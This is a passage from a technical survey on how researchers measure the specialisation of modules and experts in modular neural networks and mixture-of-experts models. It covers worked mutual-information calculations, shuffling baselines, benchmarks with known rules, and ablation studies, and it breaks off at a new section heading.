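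Robotics papers still often infer modules' roles by inspecting plots. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) plots the share of tokens that each expert in a robot-control model receives in every video frame. In more than one task, Expert 3's share rose when the robot positioned itself over a target and when it opened its gripper. This recurrence across tasks is better evidence than a single plot, but labeling the frames by action and counting the rises would show how often the share also rises at other times.

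The same approach works for regions of space. In *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020), an agent has to reach a given point in a building, and an attention mechanism weights several recurrent modules. The researchers started the agent from 200 random positions with the same goal and coloured its paths by the module with the most attention. The colours formed clusters, which the researchers compared to place cells, neurons in rats that fire at particular locations. Clusters alone are weak evidence, because the agent visits neighbouring positions in sequence and they offer similar views, so almost any rule based on the view would produce clusters. The evidence would be stronger if the same cluster appeared when the agent arrived from a different direction.

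### A blank stretch and six strips

For RIMs, the best-defined event is the long blank in the copying task, between reading the digits and reproducing them. The task fixes when the blank begins and ends, so nobody had to choose the event after seeing the activity. Goyal and colleagues found that the set of active modules had a distinct pattern during the blank, and that the network could cope with much longer blanks than it had trained on. They took both results as evidence that modules specialise in different stretches of a sequence.

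The pattern shows that activity depends on the input, but part of the pattern may follow from the design. A losing module's state doesn't change, so its query doesn't change either, and it gets the same score on the next blank input as on the last one. Once the winners' states also settle, the same modules keep winning, whether or not they do anything useful. The important task during the blank stretch is remembering the digits, and the inactive modules may be doing it.

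In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video of four balls bouncing around a box. They divided the image into six horizontal strips and gave each of six modules only one strip as input, with four modules active at a time. If activity follows objects, the active modules should be the ones whose strips contain balls.

This comparison also needs a base rate. Four of the six modules are active at a time, so under random selection the module for a strip containing a ball would be active two thirds of the time. If the balls were in four different strips, a random choice of four winners would match all of them in one frame out of 15. A perfect match isn't always possible, because when the four balls share two strips, two of the four winners have to be modules with no ball in view.

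Early in training, the modules' activity correlated strongly with the positions of the balls. Later the correlation weakened, although the network had become better at predicting where the balls would go. Goyal and colleagues suggest that because the motion is predictable, a network that has learned it can work out where a ball will be next without constantly checking the input, so the module for a given strip no longer has to win whenever a ball is there.

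If they are right, a module's wins show when it needs new input, which is different from what it keeps track of. A module could become better at following a ball while winning less often when the ball is in view, and comparing a and b would suggest that it was losing its role. The explanation is plausible, but Goyal and colleagues offer it only as a likely one, and there are others, such as active modules getting the information from the stored states of inactive ones. A researcher could test it by making a ball change course at random. If predictability explains the weaker correlation, the module for that strip should start winning again just after the change. Whatever the explanation, the result depends on when in training the researcher measures activity, so a report of a module's activity should state how far training had gone.

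### Modules that follow objects without taking turns

Lin's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modular Neural Networks for Video Prediction* (2022), examined more directly what RIMs modules attend to. Lin's version, object-centred RIMs (OC-RIMs), adds two parts to the network. The first divides each video frame into a few "slots", ideally one per object, for the modules to read. The second turns each module's state into a separate picture with a transparency mask, and the network combines these pictures to predict the next frame. Researchers can therefore see which object a module is predicting by looking at its picture, rather than inferring it from the module's wins.

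In videos of moving handwritten digits, each module mostly predicted one digit. In videos of moving coloured shapes, a module could fill in the part of a shape hidden behind another. But the modules' roles could overlap. In one example with six modules and two digits, the first two modules produced the digits and the last two produced fainter copies.

The modules didn't always stay with the same object either. At every step, Lin matched each module's picture to the most similar real object, then measured the module's longest unbroken stretch on one object. On the coloured shapes, this stretch averaged 77% of the test period across eight versions of the network. Lin suggests that modules switch because the network matches them to slots afresh at each step, and because when several modules predict the same object, one of them can switch to another object without affecting the final image.

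This division by object arose without modules taking turns. By default, all modules in OC-RIMs were active at every step, and activating fewer made the predictions worse. On the moving digits, the mean squared error of a six-module network was 76.69 with all six active, 105.99 with three active and 124.50 with two. A network with only three modules, all always active, scored 87.25, so selecting three of six modules at each step was worse than having only three. Lin suspects that modules that are often inactive don't get enough training. Goyal and colleagues had found the opposite on the copying task, where activating 30% to 70% of the modules worked best. The results may differ because the copying task rewards a network for leaving stored information unchanged, while moving digits change position in every frame.

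Lin also logged the winners in an ordinary RIMs network on the moving digits. In both clips shown, the same modules won at every step after the first two. Those modules would be "always active" for any later event, with a and b both at 100%. Every module in the fully active OC-RIMs would also have a and b at 100%, so comparing win rates would not reveal that the modules follow different objects.

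## Measuring specialisation with a number

Comparing a module's win rate inside and outside an event works well for five modules and a handful of events. An image classifier with 16 modules and 100 classes of image has 1,600 such pairs, too many to judge one by one. Researchers therefore often boil them down to one number, the mutual information between the class of an input and the module that wins it:

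I(C; M) = Σ p(c, m) ln [ p(c, m) / (p(c) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a class c and a module m. p(c, m) is the share of inputs that belong to class c and go to module m, p(c) is the class's share of all inputs, and p(m) is the module's usage, assuming one winner per input. If the class made no difference to the choice of module, p(c, m) would equal p(c)p(m) for every pair, so every logarithm and the total would be 0. A module's usage alone therefore can't produce a high value. The calculation needs only a table of counts with a row for each module and a column for each class, as *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) describes.

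Suppose half the images show dogs and half show trucks. Module 1 wins 90% of the dogs and module 2 wins 90% of the trucks. The two matching pairs then have a share of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each, while independence would give all four 0.25. The mutual information is

0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, use the same proportions in a simulation and report 0.53 bits, the same amount in a different unit.

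Mutual information can also be written as I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M|C), where H(M) is the entropy of the modules' usage and H(M|C) is the average entropy that remains within a single class. In the example, this gives 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Mutual information therefore can't exceed H(M), which is at most ln K for K modules. The example reaches 53% of its maximum, ln 2. Dividing by ln K allows comparison between networks with different numbers of modules, but a network that uses its modules unevenly can't score 1, because its H(M) is below ln K. If there are fewer classes than modules, the upper limit is the logarithm of the number of classes instead of ln K.

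### How much information chance produces

Measured mutual information is almost never 0, even if class and module are unrelated. In any finite sample, some classes will land on some modules a little more often than usage predicts. These accidents can't cancel out, because the measure has no negative values. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the average excess for r classes, s modules and n independent inputs as approximately

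(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

In Bâ's example from motor insurance, a driver's age group gives only 0.0097 nats of information about the severity of claims. An estimate from a sample of 100 drivers would be too high by about 0.03 nats, which is three times the true value.

A shuffling test measures this excess directly. Separate photographs have no runs of wins to preserve, unlike the steps of an episode, so the researcher can shuffle the class labels freely among them. The average mutual information over thousands of shuffles is the shuffled baseline, the level to expect from chance. Subtracting this baseline from the measured value tends to correct too much, as *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found in simulations, because the excess is largest when the true information is low. For example, if every dog went to module 1 and every truck to module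 2, there would be no excess to subtract.

### How SCM makes blocks of neurons compete

In Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), Rossigneux and Haroun trained modules to compete and then compared their mutual information with that of networks without competition. Their main experiments use a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, and divide fc2, the second of its three hidden fully connected layers, into modules.

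The simplest version of SCM divides the layer's 512 neurons into K blocks of neighbouring neurons, so K = 4 gives four blocks of 128. For each image, the network computes all 512 activations and each block's energy, which is the length of its activation vector. The block with the highest energy wins, and the network sets the other three to zero before passing the result to the next layer. Because SCM has no separate router, it must compute every block before choosing one, so it doesn't save computation the way a mixture-of-experts layer does.

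A hard choice of winner has no useful gradient, so SCM also applies softmax to the energies, which gives each image x a set of probabilities q(x) over the blocks. The routing loss has two parts:

L_route = (average of H(q(x)) over the batch) − H(q̄)

where q̄ is the average of q(x) over the batch. The first part is low when the network chooses confidently for each image. The second is low when the choices, taken together, use the blocks evenly. Training adds 0.1 times this loss to the ordinary classification loss.

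Suppose there are two blocks and two images, and the block probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. The average entropy per image is 0.325 and the entropy of the average is 0.693, so the loss is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for both images, the loss is 0.325 − 0.325 = 0. If they are 0.5 and 0.5 for both, it is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. Collapse onto one block and indecision therefore both give a higher loss than specialisation. The dog and truck example gave the same value with the opposite sign, because the routing loss is minus the mutual information between the image and the module.

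This loss doesn't use class labels. A network could make it equally low by sending bright photographs to one module and dark ones to another, which would leave the mutual information between class and module close to zero. But labels still shape the layer through the classification loss, which trains the activations that decide the winner. Deep in a classifier, images of one class tend to have similar activations, so almost any confident, even division of the images will follow the classes to some extent. In a set of single runs with four modules, mutual information rose with depth, from 0.406 nats in the first hidden layer to 0.505 in the second and 0.663 in the third, as expected from this explanation.

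The SCM results below use a refinement called the Gaussian ring unless stated otherwise. The ring places the neurons on a circle and lets each one belong partly to several modules, mostly to those nearby. Training adjusts each module's width within a fixed total, so a module can widen only if others narrow. With four modules, the ring raised mutual information from 0.409 to 0.638 nats and hardly changed accuracy. However, modules can share neurons, so they are less separate than plain blocks.

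### The results on ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, SCM with four modules in fc2 reached a mutual information of 0.649 nats, 47% of the maximum. An ordinary network reached 0.036, and a network trained to have clustered weights reached 0.049. Those two networks don't select a module, so Rossigneux and Haroun treated the module with the highest energy as the selected one. SCM's accuracy was 57.84%, about one percentage point below the ordinary network's 58.77% and slightly above the clustered network's 57.67%.

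A simplified case makes these values in nats easier to interpret. Suppose the four modules are used equally, and each class has a main module that receives a fixed share of its images, with the rest split evenly among the other three. A mutual information of 0.649 then corresponds to a share of about 79%. The clustered network's 0.049 corresponds to 39%, and the ordinary network's 0.036 to 37%. The share would be 25% if an image's class had no effect on which module it went to.

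Chance may account for part of both low values. The standard version of ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, 50 per class, according to *CÆNL* (2026). If Rossigneux and Haroun used those, Bâ's formula gives an excess of 99 × 3 / 10,000, or about 0.03 nats, which is most of the ordinary network's 0.036. They don't report the number of images or a shuffled baseline. However, the same calculation for 16 modules gives 0.15 nats, more than the 0.113 they measured for the clustered network, so they most likely used a larger sample and the real excess is probably smaller.

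This hardly affects SCM's own result, but it does affect the comparison that Rossigneux and Haroun emphasise, an 18-fold increase over the ordinary network. Subtracting 0.03 from both values would turn 18-fold into roughly 100-fold. The difference of about 0.6 nats is a better summary because the subtraction doesn't change it.

The effect also appears on other data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, SCM reached 0.493 nats, against 0.139 for the clustered network and 0.114 for the ordinary one, with no loss of accuracy. On two random selections of 100 ImageNet classes, SCM reached 0.506 and 0.583, while the clustered network stayed below 0.07. In two stronger image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, SCM reached 1.065 and 1.117 nats in fc2, around 80% of the maximum for four modules. Better classifiers usually separate the classes more cleanly in their activations, so these scores also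 fit the idea that SCM's division follows a grouping the classification loss has already produced.

### Even use without class information

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) describe the clustered network in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into groups and measure the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same group. With four groups, this share is about a quarter for random weights. They add a training term that raises the share, so the groups have little influence on one another. They hoped this would make the groups easier to interpret one at a time, but found that the groups specialised no more than those in ordinary networks.

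In Rossigneux and Haroun's runs, the clustered network's effective number of 3.83 out of 4 corresponds to an H(M) of 1.343 nats. Its mutual information, H(M) − H(M|C), was 0.048, so H(M|C) must have been about 1.295. Knowing the breed of dog in a photograph would barely have helped someone predict which block would respond most strongly. Even usage raises H(M), which makes high mutual information possible, but specialisation by class also requires a low H(M|C), and nothing in the clustered network's training pushed H(M|C) down.

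This is evidence against weight clustering as a source of specialisation. However, the measure uses only the strongest of four arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, so it would miss any information about the class in the relative strength of all four blocks or in a different grouping of the same neurons.

### More modules, and a learned router

Rossigneux and Haroun repeated the experiment with 8 and 16 modules. They also trained the same network with standard balancing losses and a learned router like that of a mixture-of-experts layer.

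| Modules | Method | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information (nats) | Share of ln K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clustered weights | 57.92 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 4 | Learned router | 57.60 | 0.50 | 0.361 |
| 4 | SCM | 57.92 | 0.638 | 0.460 |
| 8 | Clustered weights | 58.74 | 0.062 | 0.030 |
| 8 | Learned router | 55.50 | 0.78 | 0.375 |
| 8 | SCM | 57.79 | 0.891 | 0.428 |
| 16 | Clustered weights | 57.56 | 0.113 | 0.041 |
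| 16 | Learned router | 51.00 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 16 | SCM | 56.81 | 1.297 | 0.468 |

SCM's mutual information doubles between 4 and 16 modules but stays between 43% and 47% of its maximum. More modules divide the classes more finely, but the choice among them is about as predictable as it is with fewer.

With four modules, the learned router is close to SCM. Part of the remaining gap comes from the router's uneven use of its modules, since their effective number is only 3.25. It reaches 42% of the maximum score possible with this usage, compared with 46% for SCM. Without the Gaussian ring, SCM has less mutual information than the learned router at both 4 and 8 modules. The difference in accuracy is clearer, with the learned router 2.3 points behind SCM at 8 modules and 5.8 points behind at 16. This may reflect a real advantage of choosing by energy, but a learned router is sensitive to the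 strength of its balancing loss, so different settings might narrow the gap.

### Do the divisions make sense, and do they recur?

Mutual information would be just as high if each module took a random quarter of the classes. To test whether the groups were meaningful, Rossigneux and Haroun found each class's dominant module, the one that won most of its validation images, and compared the result with broad ImageNet categories such as dogs and vehicles. Two classes from the same category shared a dominant module about three times as often as expected by chance. With four modules of 25 classes each, chance is about 24%, so nearly three quarters of such pairs would share one. Training never used the broad categories, but dogs look alike, so dividing the classes by appearance would produce the same agreement as dividing them by meaning.

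They also asked whether a network with more modules splits the groups of classes found in a network with fewer. They trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 modules and measured pair retention, the fraction of class pairs sharing a dominant module in the coarser network that also share one in the finer network. The random baseline shuffles the classes among the finer network's modules while keeping the number of classes in each module the same.

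From 4 to 8 modules, SCM retained 28.3% of pairs, against 13.9% at random. From 8 to 16 it retained 27.2%, against 6.4%. Retention can't come near 100% when groups split, even if they split cleanly. If a module with 25 classes divides into groups of 12 and 13, only 144 of its 300 pairs stay together, which is 48%. For the step from 8 to 16, the figure is about 46%. SCM's retention is therefore roughly two fifths of the way from chance to a perfect split in the first step, and about halfway in the second.

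This is some of the better evidence that the divisions aren't accidental, because the networks started from different random weights and never had access to one another's groups. ResNet-18 gave similar results, with retention of 28% and 30% against random baselines of 13% and 7%. The clustered networks did no better than chance in the first step (21.7% against 23.7%) and only slightly better in the second (11.3% against 9.6%).

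Rossigneux and Haroun's other measure of refinement, child purity, is weaker. It is the share of a finer module's classes that come from a single coarser module, and SCM scored 69% and 72%. Rossigneux and Haroun give no random baseline for it, and the clustered networks scored 66% in the first step while retaining no more pairs than chance. Purity can be high just because one coarse module holds most of the classes, since any group of classes will then come mainly from that module. The clustered networks' classes do seem to be concentrated like this, because their random retention of 23.7% is about twice what eight equal modules would give.

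### Chosen labels and unknown computations

Mutual information depends on the labels people choose. If one module handled close-ups and another handled wide shots in every class, both would have a clear role, but their mutual information with class would be near zero. A low value is therefore evidence only against a division along the chosen labels. A high value can also mislead. If most animals were photographed against green backgrounds and most vehicles against grey ones, modules that divided the photographs by background colour would score well on the animal and vehicle labels.

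The measure also depends only on which module wins, not on what that module computes. If a router sends dogs to one of two identical experts and trucks to the other, mutual information is at its maximum, yet swapping the experts would not change the network's output. SCM rules out exact copies, because identical blocks would always have equal energies, but two blocks could still respond to different images and pass much the same information to the next layer.

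*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found that texts with similar hidden states, the vectors a language model computes for its tokens, tend to use similar experts, and that texts from different datasets have less similar hidden states. Different experts will then win on different subjects because the model represents those subjects differently, regardless of what the experts compute.

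Some papers nevertheless interpret higher mutual information between experts and domains as a sign that experts take on distinct functional roles. *Elastic MoE* (2025) does so, and reports that its training method raised the value from 0.047 to 0.063 for three domains (mathematics, common sense and code). If the three domains are equally common, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so the improved model reaches at most about 6% of it. The result supports the claim that the choice of expert depends slightly more on the domain after this training, but doesn't show whether the experts do different work.

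## Checking the measures where the right division of labour is known

A low specialisation score may only mean that researchers chose the wrong labels. They can rule this out by generating the data from a few known rules. If four rules each produce a quarter of the data, the correct division of labour for a network with four modules is one module per rule. Researchers can then compare the trained network with this division. They can also test a measure by applying it to a network built to divide the work correctly, which should get the best score, and to one that picks modules at random, which should get a poor score.

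### Four systems and one set of rules

Mittal and colleagues generated three kinds of rule-based data. In the simplest, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R equally likely rules. The correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where every rule has its own fixed α and β. If rule 1 has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0. If rule 2 has α = 0.5 and β = 3, the same inputs give 6.5. The other two kinds of data are sequences in which the rule can change at every step. In one, the rule determines which other items in the sequence to look up and how to combine them, and in the other it determines how a hidden state changes.

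The study compares four systems of roughly equal size, which differ in how much of the correct division the designers supply:

- The monolithic system is one network that receives x and c.
- The modular system has R modules. Each receives x and c and produces an output and a confidence score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the system's output is the weighted sum of the modules' outputs.
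- The "Modular-op" system computes the weights from c alone, so x can't distract it when it chooses a module.
- The "GT-Modular" system (for "ground truth") gives all the weight to the module whose number matches c.

The modular system is a soft version of competitive routing. Its modules compete for weight, but all of them contribute to the output, whereas top-k selection excludes all but the k highest-scoring modules. Mittal and colleagues left hard selection to future work, so their results are more relevant to competition in general than to the specific rule in RIMs or a mixture-of-experts layer.

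### Scoring collapse and specialisation

Two of the study's metrics measure collapse. If p(m) is module m's average weight over all the data, they are

Collapse-Avg = R/(R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R × (the smallest p(m))

The first measure adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an equal share, and the second is based only on the least used module. Both are 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 in the worst case.

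Three more metrics measure specialisation, again with 0 as the best score. Inverse mutual information is calculated by dividing the mutual information between rule and module by ln R and subtracting the result from 1. Alignment is the distance between a table of each module's average weight on each rule and the closest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Adaptation measures whether the modules' usage changes to match when the rules become more or less common.

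Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 3 is never used, and module 4 handles two rules. The usages are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, so Collapse-Avg is 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.33 and Collapse-Worst is 1. Inverse mutual information is only 0.25, because the rule fully determines the module and the module nearly determines the rule. Alignment is also 0.25 if we divide the distance by its largest possible value. The specialisation scores are therefore fairly good even though a quarter of the modules do nothing. Random activation, by contrast, shows almost no collapse but poor specialisation. Of the systems tested, only GT-Modular does well on all five metrics, as expected.

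The metrics assume that the rules are equally common and that there are as many modules as rules, as Mittal and colleagues acknowledge. If one of two rules produced 70% of the data, even a perfect division would appear flawed, scoring 0.4 on both collapse metrics and 0.12 on inverse mutual information. With more modules than rules, there would be no one-to-one assignment to use as the reference for alignment. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a language model, where nobody knows how many rules there are.

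### How far training fell short

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules, using five model sizes, five sets of rules per setting and five random starts per set. GT-Modular performed best in 61.4% of the comparisons, Modular-op in 20.5%, the monolithic system in 10.8% and the modular system in 7.3%. When compared with the monolithic system alone, the modular system won 59.6% of the time. It probably comes last among the four because GT-Modular and Modular-op, which get more help, do even better on the tasks where dividing the work is useful. These percentages don't reflect the size of each win, and the modular system's margin over the monolithic one was often small.

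The modular system specialised more than random activation would, but far less than GT-Modular, and it also suffered from collapse. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the monolithic system often did about as well as the others.

The most informative result is that Modular-op specialised only slightly better than the modular system, even though it only had to learn a table assigning one module to each rule to choose modules correctly. Distraction by x therefore can't be the main problem. A likelier cause is that every module receives c as well as x, so a large enough module can learn two rules and switch between them. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, and they suggest that a load-balancing loss or a different learning-rate schedule might help. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably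 find the right division, but they don't show that it can't.

### When the obvious division is not the best one

*MoE Routing Testbed* applies the same approach to real text. It trains small language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The models have 32 experts and k = 4, so the obvious division gives each language four experts of its own.

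However, digits, punctuation and many names appear in every language. The researchers trained a classifier to guess each token's language and used the classifier's confidence to separate language-specific tokens from generic ones. The model did worse when they forced every token to go to its language's experts than when they used a learned router. But when they forced only the half of the tokens that the classifier was most confident about, and let the router place the rest, the model did better than with any learned router they tested. If they had scored routers against the division by language without checking it, they would have penalised routers for sensible choices about punctuation.

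The paper measures specialisation by routing purity. For each expert, this is the share of its language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, and the score is the average over experts. An expert that receives only three tokens, all Thai, has a purity of 1 and counts as much as any other expert, so a partly collapsed layer could score well. The paper guards against this by also reporting utilisation, Σ min(fᵢ, 1/E), where fᵢ is expert i's share of the load and E is the number of experts. One minus the utilisation is the shortfall that Mittal and colleagues add up and then rescale to get Collapse-Avg. Across 98 configurations, models with a better combination of purity and utilisation tended to predict text better, which is some evidence that dividing the work by language helps on this data.

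*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) tests networks that model data switching between regimes, some chaotic, some oscillating and some mostly noise. When the router had the true regime labels throughout training, the error fell in the chaotic regime but rose in the two easier ones, and the total error was higher than for a single expert. Since the routing was correct, the fault probably lies in how this design combines its experts. GT-Modular's task is easier because each rule is a single function that one module can learn.

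The right number of modules may not be obvious either. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) generates artificial text from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states, and adds experts during training until more seem unnecessary. Training ended with an average of 12.4 experts over five runs, close to the point where adding experts to a standard model stopped helping much. Five would have been the wrong standard because the text also had finer structure, including hidden entities and properties.

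### A proof that routing can find hidden groups

Competitive routing can find the right division in at least one setting. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) studies data that falls into clusters. Each cluster has its own function to learn. All clusters also share another function, with a different weight in each, and these weights add up to zero. With two clusters and weights of +1 and −1, the shared function raises the output in one cluster and lowers it by the same amount in the other. A network that treats the data as a whole gets training signals that cancel out. Kawata and colleagues prove that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds.

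In the proof, the experts train first, and small random differences cause some neurons in each expert to align with one cluster's function. The router trains next. Its gradient depends on those differences, so it learns to send each cluster to the experts already aligned with that cluster's function. The experts then restart from fresh random weights and learn their clusters' functions properly. The first two steps are a rigorous version of the argument that small early advantages grow into a division of labour.

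The proof requires the experts and the router to train in separate phases, and the clusters' functions to depend on nearly unrelated directions in the input. Ordinary training doesn't meet these conditions. The proof also allows several experts to serve the same cluster. Kawata and colleagues therefore stop using top-1 selection after the router has trained and activate every expert whose score is at least zero, so that experts serving the same cluster don't compete. They prove that the network uses its experts selectively, which is weaker than proving that each expert has its own role.

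A mixture can also predict accurately even when it is unclear what each expert computes. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) analyses this problem for simple statistical experts, assuming that the number of experts is correct. When the experts' functions are close together, the guarantees for recovering each one can weaken, even though the mixture as a whole fits well. Under sparse routing, recovering an expert's function on the inputs where it is active doesn't necessarily recover it on other inputs.

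### Two digits and three measures

The remaining experiments test separation without competition for inputs. Béna and Goodman's two-digit task has a known division of labour, one digit per module. The correct answer is one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise, so the modules have to exchange some information.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. In probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new readout to identify each digit from one module's state. In ablation, they masked a module and compared the damage to each digit. In the correlation measure, they held one digit fixed and checked how similar the module's states stayed while the other digit varied. They rescaled every result so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, then computed

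F_m = (module m's score on digit 1) − (its score on digit 2)

F = |F_A − F_B| / 2

where A and B are the two modules. Suppose a readout of module A identifies digit 1 with 95% accuracy and digit 2 with 40%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.33, and F_A is 0.61. If module B has the opposite preference, F is also 0.61. If B has the same preference as A, F is 0, because the modules favour the same digit and haven't divided the work.

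All three measures showed the same late, sharp rise as the modules became more separate. This agreement is reassuring because one measure intervenes on the network and another only compares its activity. But the networks had two modules and two subtasks, so the measures had few ways to differ.

### Scarcity and a separable environment

Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions and found that specialisation was weak when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then reveals a lot about the other. It was stronger when the modules saw letters from two separate sets, because what one module learned was less useful for the other's task.

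Scarce resources also increased specialisation. When each module had its own input, the number of connections between modules mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. Module size mattered most when both modules received both digits. They specialised, though less strongly, once they were so small that one module could not recognise both digits. This fits the explanation suggested above for Mittal and colleagues' results, that a module with spare capacity can take on a second rule. A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because it left the output layer less to do.

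In one version of the network, the modules competed at the output. Each module had its own readout, and the one with the largest output value made the network's decision. Only this module received a direct training signal, while the other learned through the sparse connections between them. Specialisation was lower than with a shared readout, because one module often became the main decision-maker and had to recognise both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are arguably different roles, which their measures would not detect. A measure built around one known division of labour therefore can't detect other valid ones.

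Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit. A single score for a recurrent module can hide these changes, so researchers testing Meta-RIMs would have to record the time step at which they measured each module.

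### Why partial separation fails

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why modules are hard to specialise in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023). They study linear networks, whose course of training they can calculate exactly. They fix in advance which inputs and outputs each module connects to, so there is no routing.

In one example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Each object has three features: size (large or small), shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Each also has an identity input that is on for that object alone. The agent must produce a series of turns that depends only on the features, as well as a memorised action unique to the object. It could learn the turns from the features or from the identities, but only the features would help with an object it hasn't seen in training.

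Jarvis and colleagues call learning systematic if the network finds and learns a part of the data with lower rank than the whole. Rank is the number of independent examples needed to determine the mapping. The full data has rank 8, so the agent would have to see every object. The part that connects features to turns has rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn it 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Three are not enough when two of them differ in every feature, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Those two are opposites in a linear network, so they count as one independent example.

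Such a network learns the stronger patterns in its data first. For a dataset with three features, three copies of the identity inputs, one turn and one set of memorised actions, the published formulas give the patterns strengths of 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The strongest pattern connects both features and identities to both turns and memorised actions, so as the network learns to turn correctly from the features, it also learns to do so from the identities. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never becomes fully systematic on any dataset of this kind.

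Giving the turns and the memorised actions separate modules helps, but the module for turns still learns from the identities if it receives them as input. The mapping becomes systematic only when both the inputs and the outputs are completely separate. Putting even one identity-based output in the same module as the turns removes the benefit.

This standard is all-or-nothing, even though the contamination may be small. In the example above, a fully trained network gets 8/11, or about 73%, of its signal for a turn from the features and the rest from the identities. If the identity inputs were a tenth as strong, their share would be about 0.4%. The network would then handle new objects almost perfectly but still fail the theorem's standard.

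Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear image network on three handwritten digits placed side by side. The network had to identify each digit separately and the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In an undivided network, learning the whole number interfered with learning the separate digits. When each task had its own set of layers, the network identified the digits in new images with almost no error. Both sets of layers received the full image, so separating the outputs was enough here, perhaps because the images contained nothing like an identity input.

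These results concern fixed modules, and a learned router might separate the inputs better or worse. But they suggest a specific way a module could go wrong. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that should detect red but learns from many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to respond to the logo or other features of cars, and then do badly at finding a red ball.

### Looking for roles in the wrong parts

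A network can also divide its work without following boundaries that researchers draw. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trains a network with no built-in modules or routing on five calculations: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). A penalty during training encourages sparse weights. The researchers silenced each weight in turn, recorded how much each calculation changed, and grouped the weights by the calculations they affected. Each group kept its performance on its own calculations and did worse on the others, and the pattern recurred in independently trained networks. Because the researchers identified these groups after training, the result shows that known subtasks can separate without competition between predefined parts.

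Whether researchers find modules can depend on which parts of the network they test. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks trained on 11 known cognitive tasks and looks for parts whose removal harms one task but not another. In networks of softplus neurons, an index of this separation was 0.59 for groups of single neurons and at least 0.70 for combinations of neurons' activities. In networks of tanh neurons, the best grouping of single neurons that a search found scored only 0.08, but combinations of activities again showed a clear separation. There are far more possible combinations than groupings, so a search over combinations may find some separation by chance. Still, a low score for predefined blocks of neurons is weak evidence that the network as a whole has not divided its work.

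## Turning off the most active modules

Module ablation switches off modules in a trained network to test whether they matter. Researchers have to choose which modules to switch off, what "off" means, whether to let other modules take their place, and what to measure. Two teams that choose differently are answering different questions, even if both say they measured the modules' importance.

### Which modules to switch off

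Switching off the same module throughout gives evidence about that module. Researchers can instead switch off the current winners, which may be module 5 at one step and module 2 at the next. The damage then shows how much the network depends on its winners, but not what any one of them does. This method also disturbs the network more because it changes every step, whereas switching off a module with 60% usage directly changes only the 60% of steps on which it is active.

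Modules to turn off can be chosen at random from all modules or only from those that won, and in a large network these choices are very different. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small language model in which at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer process each token. A randomly chosen expert wins on about 1% of tokens, and blocking one had no measurable effect. Blocking an expert they had linked to words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%. But blocking the experts they had linked to numbers and to connecting words had almost no effect, because those experts rarely won on the test prompts. A lack of damage is therefore informative only if the blocked module would otherwise have won.

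Researchers may also pick the modules with the highest usage over a whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues did when they masked always-on experts in one early layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which cut its share of correct answers from 39% to 19%. But high usage isn't a dependable guide to how much a module matters on a particular input. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this in three language models in *From Observation to Intervention*. At 200 token positions per layer, they measured the change in loss after removing the winner with the highest overall usage, and again after removing the one with the lowest. Neither usage nor three other summary statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage, in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. A sample of 200 positions could easily miss a weak effect, but with the same sample size, ranking the winners by the router's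 weight for the current token did predict the damage in the last layer of one model, OLMoE.

### Zeros, averages and frozen states

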